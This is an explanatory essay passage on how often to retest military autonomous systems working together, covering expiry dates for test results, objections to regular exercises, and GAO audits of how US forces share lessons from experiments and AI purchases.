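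Richard and colleagues also recommend giving evidence that ages an expiry condition and an owner. For the air-defence unit and the strike drone from the planning stage, the entry might read:

> The crew held fire in all 60 returns. This result expires after 90 days, or sooner if either maker changes how its system responds to the other, a new crew takes over, or anyone reports a near miss. The brigade's test officer decides what to repeat.

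The 90-day limit is a guess, as most such limits will be at first. Testers can adjust a limit from experience, for instance by halving it after a failed retest and lengthening it after several successes. They should be slower to lengthen it for anything that could kill people.

### Objections to regular exercises

The most obvious objection to testing again is that exercises use fuel, range time and the attention of crews who have other work. The Department of Defense also warns that overly burdensome or outdated testing can delay useful new capabilities. These are good arguments against making every update wait for a large exercise, but much weaker arguments against a day of pairings. In a war, even a day of pairings may be too slow, and units with their own testers might have to accept a few runs before a mission.

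Exercises can also reveal capabilities to an enemy. A foreign ship that records a drone's signals every three months will learn how the drone behaves and how its makers are changing it. The enemy can then adapt, which can make the exercise's results out of date sooner. Forces can move the most sensitive tests into simulators or shielded chambers, but secrecy can also hide problems from partners. If a drone has a radio mode reserved for war, and its partners have never operated near it in that mode, they may discover on the first night of a war that it interferes with their own radios. Testing the mode indoors with those partners' radios would be better than not testing it with them at all.

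The objection to repeated testing that seems hardest to answer is that people and machines learn the exercise instead of the mission. Crews remember which valley the enemy came through last time. A learning system tested in the same desert every three months may get better there and worse elsewhere. The Department of Defense notes that a system may forget its training for rare but important situations if the situations it frequently encounters don't resemble them.

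It helps to test against a free-thinking opponent, as in the 4th Infantry Division's plans for its units to fight each other in Colorado using electronic warfare and cyberattacks (The Washington Times, 2026). But if everything changes between tests, testers can't tell whether a better result came from the new software or an easier scenario.

Testers could keep a few scenarios fixed and make the rest new. If a force succeeds in 60% of both kinds in its first event, but a year later succeeds in 90% of the fixed scenarios and only 62% of the new ones, it has mostly learned the fixed scenarios. Testers should also keep those scenarios out of the machines' training data and decide beforehand whether learning systems may retain what they learned during the event.

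### Do forces learn from one exercise to the next?

Regular exercises are much less useful if the same failure recurs because the people who could correct it never heard about it. American auditors have found weaknesses in this kind of reporting, although most of their evidence concerns data-sharing experiments and purchases rather than autonomous systems working together.

In its 2025 report on command and control, GAO found that organisations running repeated experiments had often gathered lessons but not shared them widely. Officials from the XVIII Airborne Corps said a lack of formally documented guidelines made it hard for others to copy their approach. GAO warned that organisations could spend time on problems others had already solved.

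The same report shows that people sometimes act on what they learn. Some of the combatant commands, which run American military operations, adopted a tool from the experiments that shows planners the logistics problems in a proposed operation. US Central Command said that with data-sharing methods from one event, it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. That figure measures volume, though, and a faster system can also spread mistakes faster.

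GAO recommended that the Pentagon consolidate lessons from experiments and real operations and share them across the department. GAO's website still listed the recommendation as open in February 2026. GAO had found a similar problem in 2018, HSToday reported. The Marine Corps was sharing its lessons about the F-35 fighter with other services through personal contacts such as phone calls, even though the Pentagon had set up a joint programme in 2000 for sharing lessons.

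Agencies have a similar problem when they buy AI. A GAO review found that selected agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, and that Defense Department policy did not require this. If one service discovers that its contract gives testers no access to a drone's logs, another may sign a contract with the same gap a month later.

Secrecy makes sharing harder still. GAO heard of a database that is critical to cooperation between the United States, Britain and Australia but is closed to foreigners. Such restrictions can be difficult to remove. If an American drone and a British one clash, the record could end up in a database the British can't read. Participants could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on a short, shareable account of each failure before they leave the range.

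The Army has shown some signs of improvement. GAO's *Army Modernization* (August 2026) found that it was developing its new battlefield network with some key elements of an iterative approach, in which developers build, test and revise in short cycles. After the network's large exercise in July, the commander of the 4th Infantry Division promised to spend a year refining how his soldiers fight with it and to share the lessons "across the Army", according to the U.S. Army. It is too early to know whether other divisions will use those lessons.

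In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon and the services revise their policies to require repeated cycles of testing, including the use of digital twins (computer models updated to match real systems), and continuing advice from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

An auditor could learn more about joint testing by following up on a few failures than by counting reports in a database. She might pick ten from the last exercise and ask who was responsible for fixing each one, whether other units with the same systems were warned, and whether anyone has tried to recreate the failure with the current software. If testers have tried this for only two of the ten, the force has little evidence that it fixed the other eight.
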